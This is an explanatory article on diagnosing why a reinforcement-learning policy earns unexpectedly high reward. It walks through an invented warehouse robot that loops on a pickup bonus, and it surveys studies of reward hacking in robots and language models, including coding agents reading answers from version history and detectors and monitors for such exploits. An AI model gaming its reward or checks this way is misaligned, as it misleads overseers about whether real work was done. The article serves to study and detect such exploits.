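# Inspection techniques for diagnosing why a reinforcement-learning policy earns unexpectedly high reward

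## What the diagnosis has to find

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores what just happened. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. A well-known weakness of this method is that the algorithm increases whatever reward people wrote, whether or not it tracks what they wanted. So when an agent scores far above what its designers thought possible, they have to work out where the score comes from before they can trust it.

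### Policies, rewards and value functions

Suppose a simulated warehouse robot fetches parcels from numbered storage bays and carries them to a loading dock. The example is invented, so its numbers are round and the cause of the high reward is certain. An episode, or one attempt from start to finish, lasts 200 steps unless a collision ends it early. The reward has three terms, which are named parts that the code adds up at each step: +10 for a delivery, +2 for picking up a parcel and −0.05 for every step that passes. The pickup bonus encourages an untrained robot to move towards parcels before it has made a delivery. The designers intend the code to give this bonus once per parcel.

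The robot's policy is the trained rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does. Running the policy for one episode produces a trajectory: the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. The sum of those rewards is the return. Learning algorithms often shrink later rewards before adding them up, which practitioners call discounting. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, writes the discounted return from step t onward as

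Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a delivery discounted over 25 steps counts for about 7.8 points instead of 10. With γ at 0.9 it counts for about 0.7, and the robot has little reason to bother. The warehouse totals below are plain sums, without discounting.

Two further functions look forward from a given moment. The value function V(s) is the average return the policy will collect from state s onward. Its companion Q(s, a) is the average return if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy as usual:

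V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]  and  Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

E stands for the average over all random outcomes. For example, when the robot is holding a parcel, Q gives one number for carrying it to the dock and another for putting it back on the shelf, and the gap between them measures how much the choice matters. In practice, a neural network estimates these functions from the same rewards that train the policy, so any flaw in the reward will also appear in the value estimates.

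The designers think a good policy can make a delivery every 25 steps, or eight in a 200-step episode. Its return would be 8 × 10 for deliveries plus 8 × 2 for pickups minus 200 × 0.05 for time, or 86. The trained policy earns 170.

### Why train a strong learner on an unfinished reward

Few teams expect to get a reward right at the first attempt. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked researchers who had published self-driving work how they arrived at their reward functions. They received answers about eight publications. In all eight cases, the researchers had written a weighted sum of terms and then adjusted the weights or the terms until the learner drove acceptably.

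Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic describe reward design in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) as a loop of proposing a reward, training a policy on it, evaluating the behaviour, and revising the reward. Language models now write many of the candidate rewards, which speeds up the loop and produces more candidates. In one run on a button-pressing task, a model wrote eight reward functions at once, and the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

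A team testing a draft reward for loopholes needs a strong learner, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured this effect in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks and trained agents of varying capability on them, mostly by changing the size of the network. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. On four of the nine rewards, the change came suddenly, past a certain network size. Finding no loopholes with a small network is therefore weak evidence that a large one won't find any.

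Designers should read the reward code for flaws, but a list of flaws does not show which ones a policy will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports experiments on a small language model trained on an automated judge's verdicts. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers fell into any of 14 families of cheating, so an observer would have learned almost nothing from watching the untrained model. In four runs, the experimenters blocked one pattern of cheating and tried to predict which pattern would replace it. Predictions based only on the judge's error rates were wrong in all four runs, while predictions recorded before training that also used samples of the starting model's behavior were right in three. Four runs is a small sample, and a judge of text differs from a robot simulator, but the result is a reason to train the policy and see which flaws it exploits.

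Some developers now search for exploits as a separate job. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" that probed coding environments for exploits before training began. Xiaomi's engineers closed the leaks it found and reran it until it found nothing. They still checked trajectories during training, since the policy might find shortcuts the agent had missed. For a post with the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain collected the views of 18 people in the business of building training environments, and consistently heard that resistance to such exploits was the most important mark of quality.

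A stronger learner is more likely to find both loopholes and clever, legitimate strategies that the designers overlooked, and the two look alike on a training curve.

### Skill, exploit or fault

The policy may have earned its 170 through skill. Each honest delivery brings 12 points, counting the pickup, so fifteen deliveries in 200 steps would earn exactly 180 − 10 = 170. That requires a delivery about every 13 steps, and the designers may have been too pessimistic about the routes. Krakovna and colleagues give a famous example of surprising skill: Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game of Go against Lee Sedol, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal. They place such moves on a spectrum with loophole-finding and concede that nobody has an objective way to tell the two apart. Whether a behavior counts as skill or a loophole depends on the intended objective, meaning what the designers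 wanted, which the reward function only attempts to specify.

An exploit is behaviour that earns high reward without serving the intended objective. The code may work exactly as written and still reward the wrong behaviour. Bonuses for partial progress, such as one for picking up a parcel, are a common cause of exploits because they can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

The remaining possibility is that the simulator or the scoring code does not work as intended. Some of these faults give high reward whatever the policy does. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, has a table that separates such faults from the agents' own shortcuts. One shortcut was reading the answer out of a project's version history, which had an incidence of 4.6 to 20.5% before the team blocked it. The environment faults include a grader that applied the reference solution itself, with an incidence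 of 2.5%. Watching the agent would not explain the reward in that case, because the fault is in the grader.

Other faults raise reward only when the policy acts on them. Some of Pan and colleagues' agents, for example, used a bug that froze their plane at the start of a video-game level while the reward for staying alive kept accumulating. This behaviour is an exploit that earns reward because of a bug. Krakovna and colleagues count such cases as specification gaming, their name for exploits in general, arguing that the designers had wrongly assumed the simulator's physics to be sound. That seems right as a definition, but someone who has to repair the system still needs to know whether to rewrite the reward or fix the code.

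When a simulator bug is suspected, Bista suggests first checking whether a scripted policy, a few hand-written rules with no learning, can reproduce the anomaly. In the Edinburgh and Anthropic study, the researchers scripted two simulated humanoids to hop facing backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much as the best learned policies on tasks meant to reward walking and crawling. They reasonably concluded that the reward was at fault, rather than a quirk of the learning process. The check is therefore useful for showing that the environment rewards the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether a badly chosen reward or a bug is responsible.

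In the same study, nine of 67 learned policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and the two raters, both authors, judged all nine unnatural. A high score was therefore not proof of the intended behaviour. The raters also gave the lowest possible mark for naturalness in 70 of their 73 ratings on the humanoid tasks, so the high scorers were no odder than the rest, and the results don't show that a high score is itself a sign of cheating.

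### What the warehouse robot is doing

The robot walks 20 steps to bay 3 and picks up a parcel. It then puts the parcel back and picks it up again, repeating this until time runs out, for 90 pickups in all. The code keeps an "already paid" flag on each parcel so that the robot gets the pickup bonus only once, but putting a parcel back at bay 3 resets the flag. The robot earns 180 points for the 90 pickups and loses 10 for the 200 steps, so it scores 170 without delivering anything.

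Training led to the loop because it earns more points per step. One round takes two steps and nets 1.90 points, or 0.95 a step, while a legitimate delivery nets 10.75 points over 25 steps, or 0.43 a step. The policy is exploiting a fault in the scoring code. The designers don't know any of this yet and have only the policy, a simulator and a reward nearly twice what they expected.

### A different failure: goal misgeneralization

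Exploits are easy to confuse with goal misgeneralization, which leads to low reward rather than high. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the term to an agent that remains competent when conditions change but earns low reward because it behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal, one that coincided with the intended goal during training. Their best-known agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end, and it kept running to the end after the experimenters moved the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that this can happen even when the reward is correct. They also distinguish it from cases where the agent no longer does anything coherent.

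An exploit, by contrast, depends on a flaw in what the environment rewards, and it produces a high score under the training conditions. A team investigating an unexpected return of 170 is trying to determine whether it comes from an exploit, a fault or real skill. If the reward is sound, searching it for loopholes will not explain why an agent fails in a new setting.

One policy can have both problems, though. Suppose a programmer moves the faulty flag from bay 3 to bay 5 without retraining the robot. If the policy responds to whatever marks the bay where the flag resets, the robot will go to bay 5 and keep earning bonuses. If the policy has only learned to go to bay 3, the robot will shuffle its parcel there as before, collect the bonus once, lose 10 points for time and finish on −8. That would be goal misgeneralization measured against the draft reward, because the robot would still carry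 out its routine competently, but in a bay where it can no longer collect the bonus repeatedly.

### From the reward term to the environment feature

Localization means naming the cause of an exploit at two levels. The upper level is the term in the reward function that rewards the behaviour, here the pickup bonus. The lower level is the environment feature that makes the behaviour possible, here the flag reset at bay 3.

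Finding the term does not reveal the feature. Suppose the designers discover that pickups brought in 180 points. Ninety payments of 2 points fit several stories:

- The robot lifts ninety different parcels from well-stocked shelves and sets each one down again. The flag works, and the mistake was to pay for pickups that lead nowhere.
- The flag fails everywhere, and the robot happens to have settled at bay 3.
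- The flag fails at bay 3 only.

Each explanation calls for a different repair. In the first case, the designers might subtract the 2 points whenever the robot sets a parcel down anywhere but the dock, so that circling earns nothing. In the second they have to rewrite the reward code, and in the third they have to find out what is different about one bay. Deleting the pickup bonus would remove the exploit in all three cases, but an untrained robot would lose the hint that leads it to its first delivery, and the broken flag would still affect any other code that relies on it.

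Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, explain in general terms why the lower level needs its own search. In their model, people choose a reward that would produce the right behaviour in the environment as they picture it, which can go wrong when the real environment is different. Their simplest case has two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who has mixed up the switches may write a reward that is correct given their beliefs but sends the agent to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in some such cases no reward can satisfy the supervisor's expectations in both the imagined environment and the real one. Rereading the reward will not expose the mistake, which is a false belief about the switches. The warehouse designers similarly believe that a parcel that has earned its reward cannot earn it again, which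 is false at bay 3.

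## Checking that the reward is higher than it should be

A return of 170 is surprising only in comparison with another number. The warehouse designers estimated 86, but they may have underestimated the robot. More reliable comparisons are an upper limit calculated by hand from the reward function, a count of successes made without the reward code, and the return of a policy they already trust. Before making any of these comparisons, they need to confirm that the robot really earned 170.

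### Start with the log and the scoring code

A fault in the log would invalidate every later comparison, and checking for one takes little work. The designers record every step of one episode and add up its rewards outside the training code. If the sum differs from the logged return, the logger may be merging several episodes or failing to reset its total between them. The sum is 170, which matches the logged return, so the log is right.

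The scoring code can be wrong even when the log is right. In *Episode reward is too high to be true*, a January 2025 question on the MathWorks user forum, Tan described a step reward that should have stayed between −80 and 80. Episodes lasted 45 steps, so none should have earned more than 3,600, yet the training table showed 187,717. Tan later found that the agent was sending actions outside their limits of −1 and 1. According to the documentation, that type of agent does not enforce the limits, so the environment has to. Random actions had produced normal rewards, presumably because they stayed inside the limits. A test of scoring code should therefore replay the trained policy's actions.

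Tiny environments with known rewards can catch some of these faults before a long run. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, a software guide, describes "probe" environments for language models that last one turn and give a reward of either +1 or −1. Any other total in the log points to a fault in how the reward reaches the learner.

### Work out a ceiling by hand

Tan's 3,600 is the crudest kind of ceiling, the largest reward for one step multiplied by the number of steps. In the warehouse, the largest reward for one step is 10 − 0.05 = 9.95, for a delivery, so the ceiling over 200 steps is 1,990. A higher return would prove an error in the scoring or the log. A return of 170 is far below the ceiling, so this check can't show whether it is too high.

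A tighter upper bound on the return counts only what the robot could earn from genuine deliveries. Suppose the bay nearest the dock is eight steps away. A round trip takes 16 steps, plus one to pick up the parcel and one to unload it. Even if every parcel were in that bay, a robot starting at the dock could finish only eleven deliveries in 200 steps, for a return of 11 × 12 − 10 = 122. It would take fifteen deliveries to explain the return of 170, and they don't fit in 200 steps.

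This ceiling depends on the designers' assumptions that the robot carries one parcel at a time and cannot walk through shelves. A simulator bug could break either assumption. A return above 122 shows that the robot is doing something the designers did not account for, though it may still be delivering parcels.

### Count successes separately

The designers can settle that question by counting the parcels at the dock when the episode ends, and in this case there are none. They should base the count on the parcels' positions in the simulator, because a counter that shares code with the reward may share its bugs.

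Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that some outside measure of this kind is necessary. They study language models that earn a reward of 1 when an automatic checker accepts an answer and 0 otherwise. The checker could give the same verdicts in a world where every accepted answer is correct and in one where some are wrong. Training uses only the verdicts, so the training records would be statistically identical in both worlds, down to the model's parameters and gradients. Any alarm that relies on those records alone would therefore go off equally often in both.

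The proof assumes no prior knowledge of which accepted answers are correct. The warehouse designers know that shuffling a parcel is not delivering it, but that knowledge came from outside the reward. Moya and colleagues get such knowledge from audits, which reveal whether a sample of accepted answers is correct.

They also work out when reward rises while correctness falls. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is p(1 − q), and it falls whenever

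p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

For example, suppose the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. The average reward rises by a fifth, but accepted answers that are correct fall from 45% to 36% of all answers.

### Compare with a policy the designers trust

A success count still needs a standard, since few policies succeed every time. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, take theirs from a reference policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. They say that reward hacking occurs when

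J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

Here π is the policy trained on the draft reward, π_base is the reference policy, R is the true reward (a formula for the intended objective), and J is the average discounted return. The draft reward must also correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, which excludes draft rewards that never made sense. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still uses this definition.

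Laidlaw and colleagues tested it in five settings. In three of them, they could compare the reference policy with policies trained on a flawed reward and policies trained on the true reward in a realistic simulator. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Setting | Reference policy | Trained on flawed reward | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
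| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In the warehouse, a scripted policy that fetches one parcel after another might deliver six and earn 62. The trained robot earns 170 and delivers none, so it easily meets the definition. The definition might not cover a subtler exploit, such as a robot that delivers seven parcels and spends its spare steps on the pickup loop. That robot would beat the script on deliveries while still exploiting the broken flag.

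### Pan and colleagues' experiments

The three settings in the table come from a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, which also included the Atari game Riverraid. Each of the study's nine flawed rewards gave the right quantities the wrong weights, substituted a different quantity, or measured the right quantity over too small an area. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine, including the four with sudden shifts.

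One of those shifts happened in a task where a few cars join a motorway from a ramp. The objective was a short average commute, but the flawed reward was for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. The cars already on the motorway, which outnumbered those on the ramp, then never had to brake, so average speed rose even though the ramp cars stayed still. Checking whether the flawed and true rewards were correlated would not have been a reliable safeguard, because in most of the tasks the correlation stayed positive even for policies that exploited the difference between them.

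Whether true reward has fallen depends on how it is defined. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the view of a patient with little money and used the expected cost of treatment as the true reward. A doctor might well disagree with that choice of true reward.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether detectors could spot a bad policy without access to the true reward. They gave the detectors a trusted policy, usually a small network with acceptable results, and 74 other policies to classify. One author had labelled each of the 74 as acceptable or problematic based on its true reward, leaving out ambiguous cases. The detectors measured how far each policy's action probabilities differed from the trusted policy's in the same situations, then took the average or range of those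 differences over an episode.

The results varied by task. Pan and colleagues scored each detector by how often it would rank a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. A detector using average differences scored 88.9% on one traffic task but 45.2% on the pandemic task. One using the range scored 88.1% on the pandemic task but 57.1% on another traffic task. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and with only 10 to 23 policies per task, even the good scores are imprecise. The approach also has difficulty distinguishing surprising skill from problematic behavior, because a policy that has found a much better route will differ from the trusted one too.

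### An automatic rule: high return, low success

A simpler check compares return directly with success rate. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write bonuses for partial progress in small grid worlds, where an agent might have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. After a trial run of 500 episodes, their program flagged the code if the mean return, including bonuses, was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 0.2. The language model then received the numbers and a warning, and revised its code, up to three times. In one case, its code gave a bonus of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

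The warehouse robot, with a return of 170 and no successes, would also trigger the flag. So would a half-trained robot that had picked up ten different parcels but not yet learned to deliver any, since it would earn 20 − 10 = 10. Wang and colleagues suspect that their own experiments had false alarms like this. When they removed the rule, success on the KeyCorridor task rose from 71% to 100%, though with only three runs per condition. Raising the return threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 gave slightly better results on one task and slightly worse on another, so 0.5 is not clearly the better threshold.

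The rule fails on locomotion tasks, where a simulated body earns reward at every step for moving forward. These tasks have no endpoint to reach, so the software recorded every episode as unsuccessful, even though returns on one task reached about 2,000. The rule therefore flagged every trial, and the language model responded by removing bonuses that worked. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with a check for falling or flat returns. This stopped the false alarms, but the policies did not reliably improve.

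On grid worlds, the full procedure looks impressive at first. The table shows average success rates from about ten runs in each condition.

| How the bonuses came about | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No bonuses | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Language model, one attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised using training numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using numbers and a fixed list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
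| Revised using numbers, the list and triggered warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The fixed list, which does not depend on the agent's behavior, may account for much of the improvement. The triggered warnings added 10 and 16 points, but the results varied too much between runs to rule out chance. Wang and colleagues ran a stricter comparison with three language models, giving the single attempt the same detailed instructions as the revisions. None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also tried a procedure without warnings. The language model wrote two candidate reward functions, the program selected between them by success and return, the model wrote two revisions, and the best function went on to full training. This did at least as well on average with the same number of model calls and training episodes. The experiments therefore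 do not show that the triggered warnings repaired the rewards.

### The 2025 study of six detectors

In a larger test, reported in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built six detectors for different kinds of exploit and ran them on 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. Experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and judged 21.3% to contain reward hacking. On the labelled episodes, 78.4% of those the combined detectors flagged were real cases (precision), and the detectors flagged 81.7% of all real cases (recall). They therefore caught about 375 of 459 cases and raised about 100 false alarms.

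Some of the study's numbers are hard to reconcile. Fifteen environments, five algorithms and ten repetitions make 750 training runs, or about 20 episodes each, yet the researchers report that hacking usually begins between episodes 200 and 800. Both could be true if they kept only a small sample from each run, but they describe no such sampling. They also give two values, 0.808 and 0.863, for how well the combined detectors separate good episodes from bad overall. They report training one comparison method on 2,156 episodes without hacking, but that is the size of the whole labelled set, 21.3% of which contains hacking. In January 2026 they revised the paper and renamed it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The 2025 accuracy figures are weak evidence until someone explains the discrepancies.

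Even if taken at face value, the figures apply only where the objective can already be measured. Two of the six detectors compare the training reward with a true reward, and Shihab and colleagues list the need for a well-defined objective as a limitation.

### What a flag leaves unknown

By this point the warehouse designers know that the log is right, the return is higher than honest deliveries could earn, and no parcel has arrived. They have good reason to stop trusting the policy, but they do not yet know enough to repair anything. The detectors above have the same limit. Shihab and colleagues' detectors assign an episode to a broad category, such as "specification gaming", without identifying the term that produced the reward or the feature that allowed it. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) criticises earlier tests on coding agents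 for checking only whether an exploit is present, on the grounds that locating it does more to make rewards robust.

The pickup bonus is the obvious explanation for the high reward, since there are no parcels at the dock. Before the time cost, the robot earned 180 points, which fits ninety pickups at 2 points each. It also fits eighteen delivery payments of 10 points, which faulty code might have made for parcels that never arrived. Both explanations give the same total, but a log of each reward term would distinguish them.

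## Splitting the return into reward terms

The designers record each reward term separately to find out whether the 180 points came from pickups or from false delivery rewards. This takes only a few lines of code, but there are several ways to misread the result.

### Keeping the log

Hand-written rewards are usually weighted sums. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, a system in which a language model assembles rewards from reusable parts, write them as

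R(s, a) = w₁m₁(s, a) + w₂m₂(s, a) + … + w_K m_K(s, a)

where each m is a term, each w is its weight and K is the number of terms. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, the return splits in the same way. If C_k is everything that term k contributed during an episode, then

C_k = Σₜ w_k m_k(sₜ, aₜ)  and  G = C₁ + C₂ + … + C_K

The split also works for discounted returns, provided every term at step t has the same discount.

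To obtain these totals, programmers make the reward function return its terms along with their sum. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system in which a language model writes the reward code, required every reward function to return the total and a dictionary of named terms. The training code should record each weighted term at every step and check that the terms add up to the reward the learner received.

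A language model can split the reward into terms when older code returns only one number. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a model the reward code for a simulated system of four connected water tanks. The reward penalizes errors in two water levels and abrupt changes to the pumps. The model had to write a function that returned each part separately and named it. If the code crashed, a second model suggested how to fix it.

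Kim and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 matched about 97% of users' questions to the right explanation tool, but they give no accuracy figure for the rewritten rewards. Their prompt also doesn't require the parts to add up to the original reward. A programmer can check whether they do by running both functions on the same recorded steps. For example, with two level errors of 0.2 and 0.1 and a pump penalty of 0.09, the original reward is −(4 + 1 + 0.09) = −5.09, because the code multiplies each squared error by 100. A rewrite that lost the factor of 100 would give −0.14 and fail the check.

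### The warehouse totals

The designers compare the trained robot with the good policy they had in mind and with the scripted policy that makes six deliveries.

| Term | Expected | Scripted policy | Trained policy | Trained minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 80 | 60 | 0 | −80 |
| Pickups | 16 | 12 | 180 | +164 |
| Time | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Return | 86 | 62 | 170 | +84 |

The scoring code awarded no points for deliveries, which rules out the eighteen false awards. Pickups account for the whole excess and also make up for the 80 missing delivery points.

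Shares and rates make the contrast clearer. Dividing by the sum of the terms' sizes, ignoring their signs, gives pickups a share of 95% (180 of 190 points), compared with an expected 15%. This is better than dividing by the return, which would give 106% because the time cost is negative. The robot also collects a pickup bonus every 2.2 steps on average, when the designers expected one every 25.

PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL*, a guide for users of its TorchRL software, recommends checking whether an agent favours one component of the reward, since one may be easier to optimize than the rest. The warehouse robot fails this check, but so would the policy its designers wanted, which would earn 75% of its points from deliveries. A dominant component is therefore suspicious only if it differs from the one that should dominate.

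Earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training, can show when the exploit began. Suppose the designers saved four:

| Training completed | Deliveries | Pickups | Time | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 | 4 | −10 | 14 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | −10 | 50 |
| 75% | 20 | 134 | −10 | 144 |
| 100% | 0 | 180 | −10 | 170 |

The return rises throughout training, but delivery points peak halfway through and then fall. At the 75% checkpoint, the robot makes two deliveries and spends the rest of the episode on the pickup loop.

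None of these numbers identifies bay 3. The record of individual steps adds only that a bonus arrives every second step, which leaves no time to walk between bays. The log still doesn't show whether the flag is broken or the shelf was stocked with ninety parcels.

Similar splits have exposed exploits in language models. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a model trained to write biographies for a reward with three components. Its overall score looked high after training, but the breakdown showed that the score for detail had risen from 0.30 to 0.96 while correctness had fallen from 0.23 to 0.11.

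In the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) reports a similar failure in a model that answers questions with a search tool. The reward summed a correctness score, a score for grounding the answer in the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive, repeated and malformed searches. Between training steps 500 and 1,000, the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, even though the training reward had climbed to about 0.50. Verma attributes this to the terms that rewarded good search behaviour whether or not the answer was right.

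### How the numbers can mislead

A policy can earn the expected return from an unexpected mix of reward terms. Suppose a half-trained robot wanders for a while, reaches bay 3 late and makes only 48 pickups. It earns 96 − 10 = 86, exactly what the designers expected from a good policy. Compared with that policy, it has lost 80 points on deliveries and gained 80 on pickups. The designers should therefore check the terms even when the return seems reasonable.

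Logged values may also differ from what the terms contributed to the reward. One of Ma and colleagues' examples starts from a human-written reward for two simulated hands that must pour from a kettle into a bucket. The reward is 1, plus a term for bringing the spout to the bucket, minus each hand's distance from its handle. The log records the distances as positive numbers and leaves out the 1. At the first checkpoint, the logged values are 0.00 for the spout term and 0.93 and 1.47 for the distances. They add up to 2.40, but the reward is 1 + 0 − 0.93 − 1.47 = −1.40. By the last checkpoint, the reward has risen to −0.23 but the logged sum has fallen to 1.31, so anyone adding up the log would wrongly conclude that the policy was getting worse at earning reward.

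When reward terms are multiplied, there is no unique way to divide a gain in reward between them. Suppose a reward is speed times accuracy, speed rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and accuracy from 0.2 to 0.4. The reward rises from 0.10 to 0.36. If speed changes first, it accounts for 0.08 of the gain, but if accuracy changes first, speed accounts for 0.16. PyTorch suggests multiplying components when an agent favours one of them, which can make the next diagnosis harder.

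The same difficulty arises when one term acts as a gate on others. Verma's eventual fix was the reward

F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · B

where F1 is the correctness score, B combines the other four terms, and σ is a smooth function that rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. With B fixed at 0.4, raising F1 from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the gated part from 0.124 to 0.187. A log of that part alone would suggest that search behaviour had improved by half, when only correctness had changed. The log should keep F1, B and the gate's value in separate columns.

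Clipping and normalization change rewards before they reach the learner. PyTorch recommends keeping rewards between −1 and 1, because large rewards dominate small ones. If the warehouse code does this by capping rewards at 1, the learner receives the same reward for a delivery as for a pickup. The pickup loop then earns 90 − 110 × 0.05 = 84.5, while eight deliveries with their pickups earn 16 − 184 × 0.05 = 6.8. The loop therefore earns about 12 times as much during training, but the unclipped log shows it earning only about twice as much (170 against 86).

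Dividing rewards by their recent standard deviation can also mislead designers, by making a fixed bonus appear to shrink in a log of normalized rewards. When the robot makes only two pickups per episode and no deliveries, the standard deviation is about 0.2, so the 2-point bonus becomes 10. Once the robot is looping, the standard deviation is about 1, so the same bonus becomes 2. Designers therefore need the values before and after each transformation.

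Another misleading case is potential-based shaping, which gives a robot hints about progress through a term of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is the potential, a score of how promising a state is, and s′ is the state that follows s. Suppose Φ is −0.5 times the number of steps from the dock. Without discounting, a trip to a bay 20 steps away contributes −10 and the trip back contributes +10. After eight round trips the total is zero, even though the term changed the reward at every step. The intermediate potentials cancel, or telescope, leaving only the difference between the final and initial potentials.

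With γ at 0.99, the potentials no longer cancel in a plain sum. While the robot shuffles its parcel at bay 3, where Φ is −10, the term equals −9.9 + 10 = 0.1 at every step. Over the whole episode, including the walk there, the logged values add up to about +9. If each value is discounted before summing, the potentials cancel again and the total is about −1.3. The designers should use discounted sums for this term, or they may investigate an exploit that doesn't exist.

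A coarse reward term can hide which behaviour earned the reward. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that is supposed to trot but pulls itself along with its front legs and drags the hind ones. If the reward is one point per metre, both gaits earn 20 points for 20 metres. In the warehouse, if the designers merged pickups and deliveries into one "parcel handling" term, they would see 180 points against an expected 96 and might take this for unusually good work. Separating first pickups from repeated ones would expose the loop, but the designers would have to think of that distinction first.

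The method doesn't work when the reward is a single learned score. Suppose the designers replace their three terms with a neural network trained on people's ratings of video clips, and the network outputs 0.85 at each of the 200 steps. The return is again 170, but the log has only one row, so there are no separate terms to compare.

### From term statistics to a repair

Ma and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that term statistics help people or programs revise a reward. Their system trained a policy on each candidate reward and recorded every term and a separate measure of task performance at regular checkpoints. A language model read these numbers and rewrote the best candidate. When Ma and colleagues removed the term statistics and kept only the performance scores, the average result on simulated robot tasks fell by 28.6%.

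That experiment measures how well the new rewards taught the task, and fixing an exploit may require different changes. The prompt advises rewriting the whole reward if success stays near zero, rescaling any term that is much larger than the others, and changing or discarding any term whose value barely changes. *RF-Agent* (2026) reuses this feedback and gives similar advice about terms that barely change or are too large.

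In the warehouse, the time cost is −10 at every checkpoint because every episode lasts 200 steps. The advice would make this term a candidate for removal, although it has nothing to do with the exploit. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the posture term of a running humanoid stayed between 3.0 and 3.3, and the language model wrote that it had little effect on learning. The term would also have stayed flat if the humanoid had held the right height from the start. The next reward scored better, 4.37 against 3.79, but the model had rescaled two terms and added a third, so the improvement doesn't show that it was right about the posture term.

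The advice about large terms at least leads to the pickup bonus. If the bonus were halved to 1, the loop would still earn more (90 − 10 = 80) than eight deliveries (80 + 8 − 10 = 78). At 0.5, the deliveries would earn 74 and the loop only 35, but the flag at bay 3 would still be broken.

Liu and colleagues use the statistics more systematically. Their program calculates how closely each term's value follows task performance during training, allowing for delays, and combines this correlation with a language model's judgement to set the weights. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall together exactly, and −1 means they move in opposite directions. For the four warehouse checkpoints, the plain correlation between pickup points and deliveries is −0.75, so the method would count against the exploited term. If the designers used the return as their measure of performance, the correlation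 would be 0.98 and the method would favour the exploit. The method therefore depends on the same independent count of successes that revealed the problem.

One tip in their prompt could also backfire. It recommends terms whose values changed a lot during training, on the grounds that these are likely to be more effective. In the warehouse, that is the pickup term.

Liu and colleagues tested their system on three tasks with parts of it removed. Without the calculated correlations, average performance fell to 63.9% of the full system's. Most of that drop came from a block-stacking task, where the score fell from 0.313 to 0.044, but the full system's results on that task varied widely between runs. Removing the written analysis of the task and the training results lowered the average to 53.3%, but the language model still received the raw training feedback. These comparisons don't isolate what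 the term statistics contribute. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues planted a known exploit to check whether the statistics led to its cause.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that this kind of feedback will bring only modest repairs. It tested 30 design choices for systems that revise rewards, and only four clearly helped, including summarizing the feedback for the language model. Further rounds of revision helped less and less, which the paper attributes to language models mostly adjusting the weights in a sum of reward terms and seldom changing its structure.

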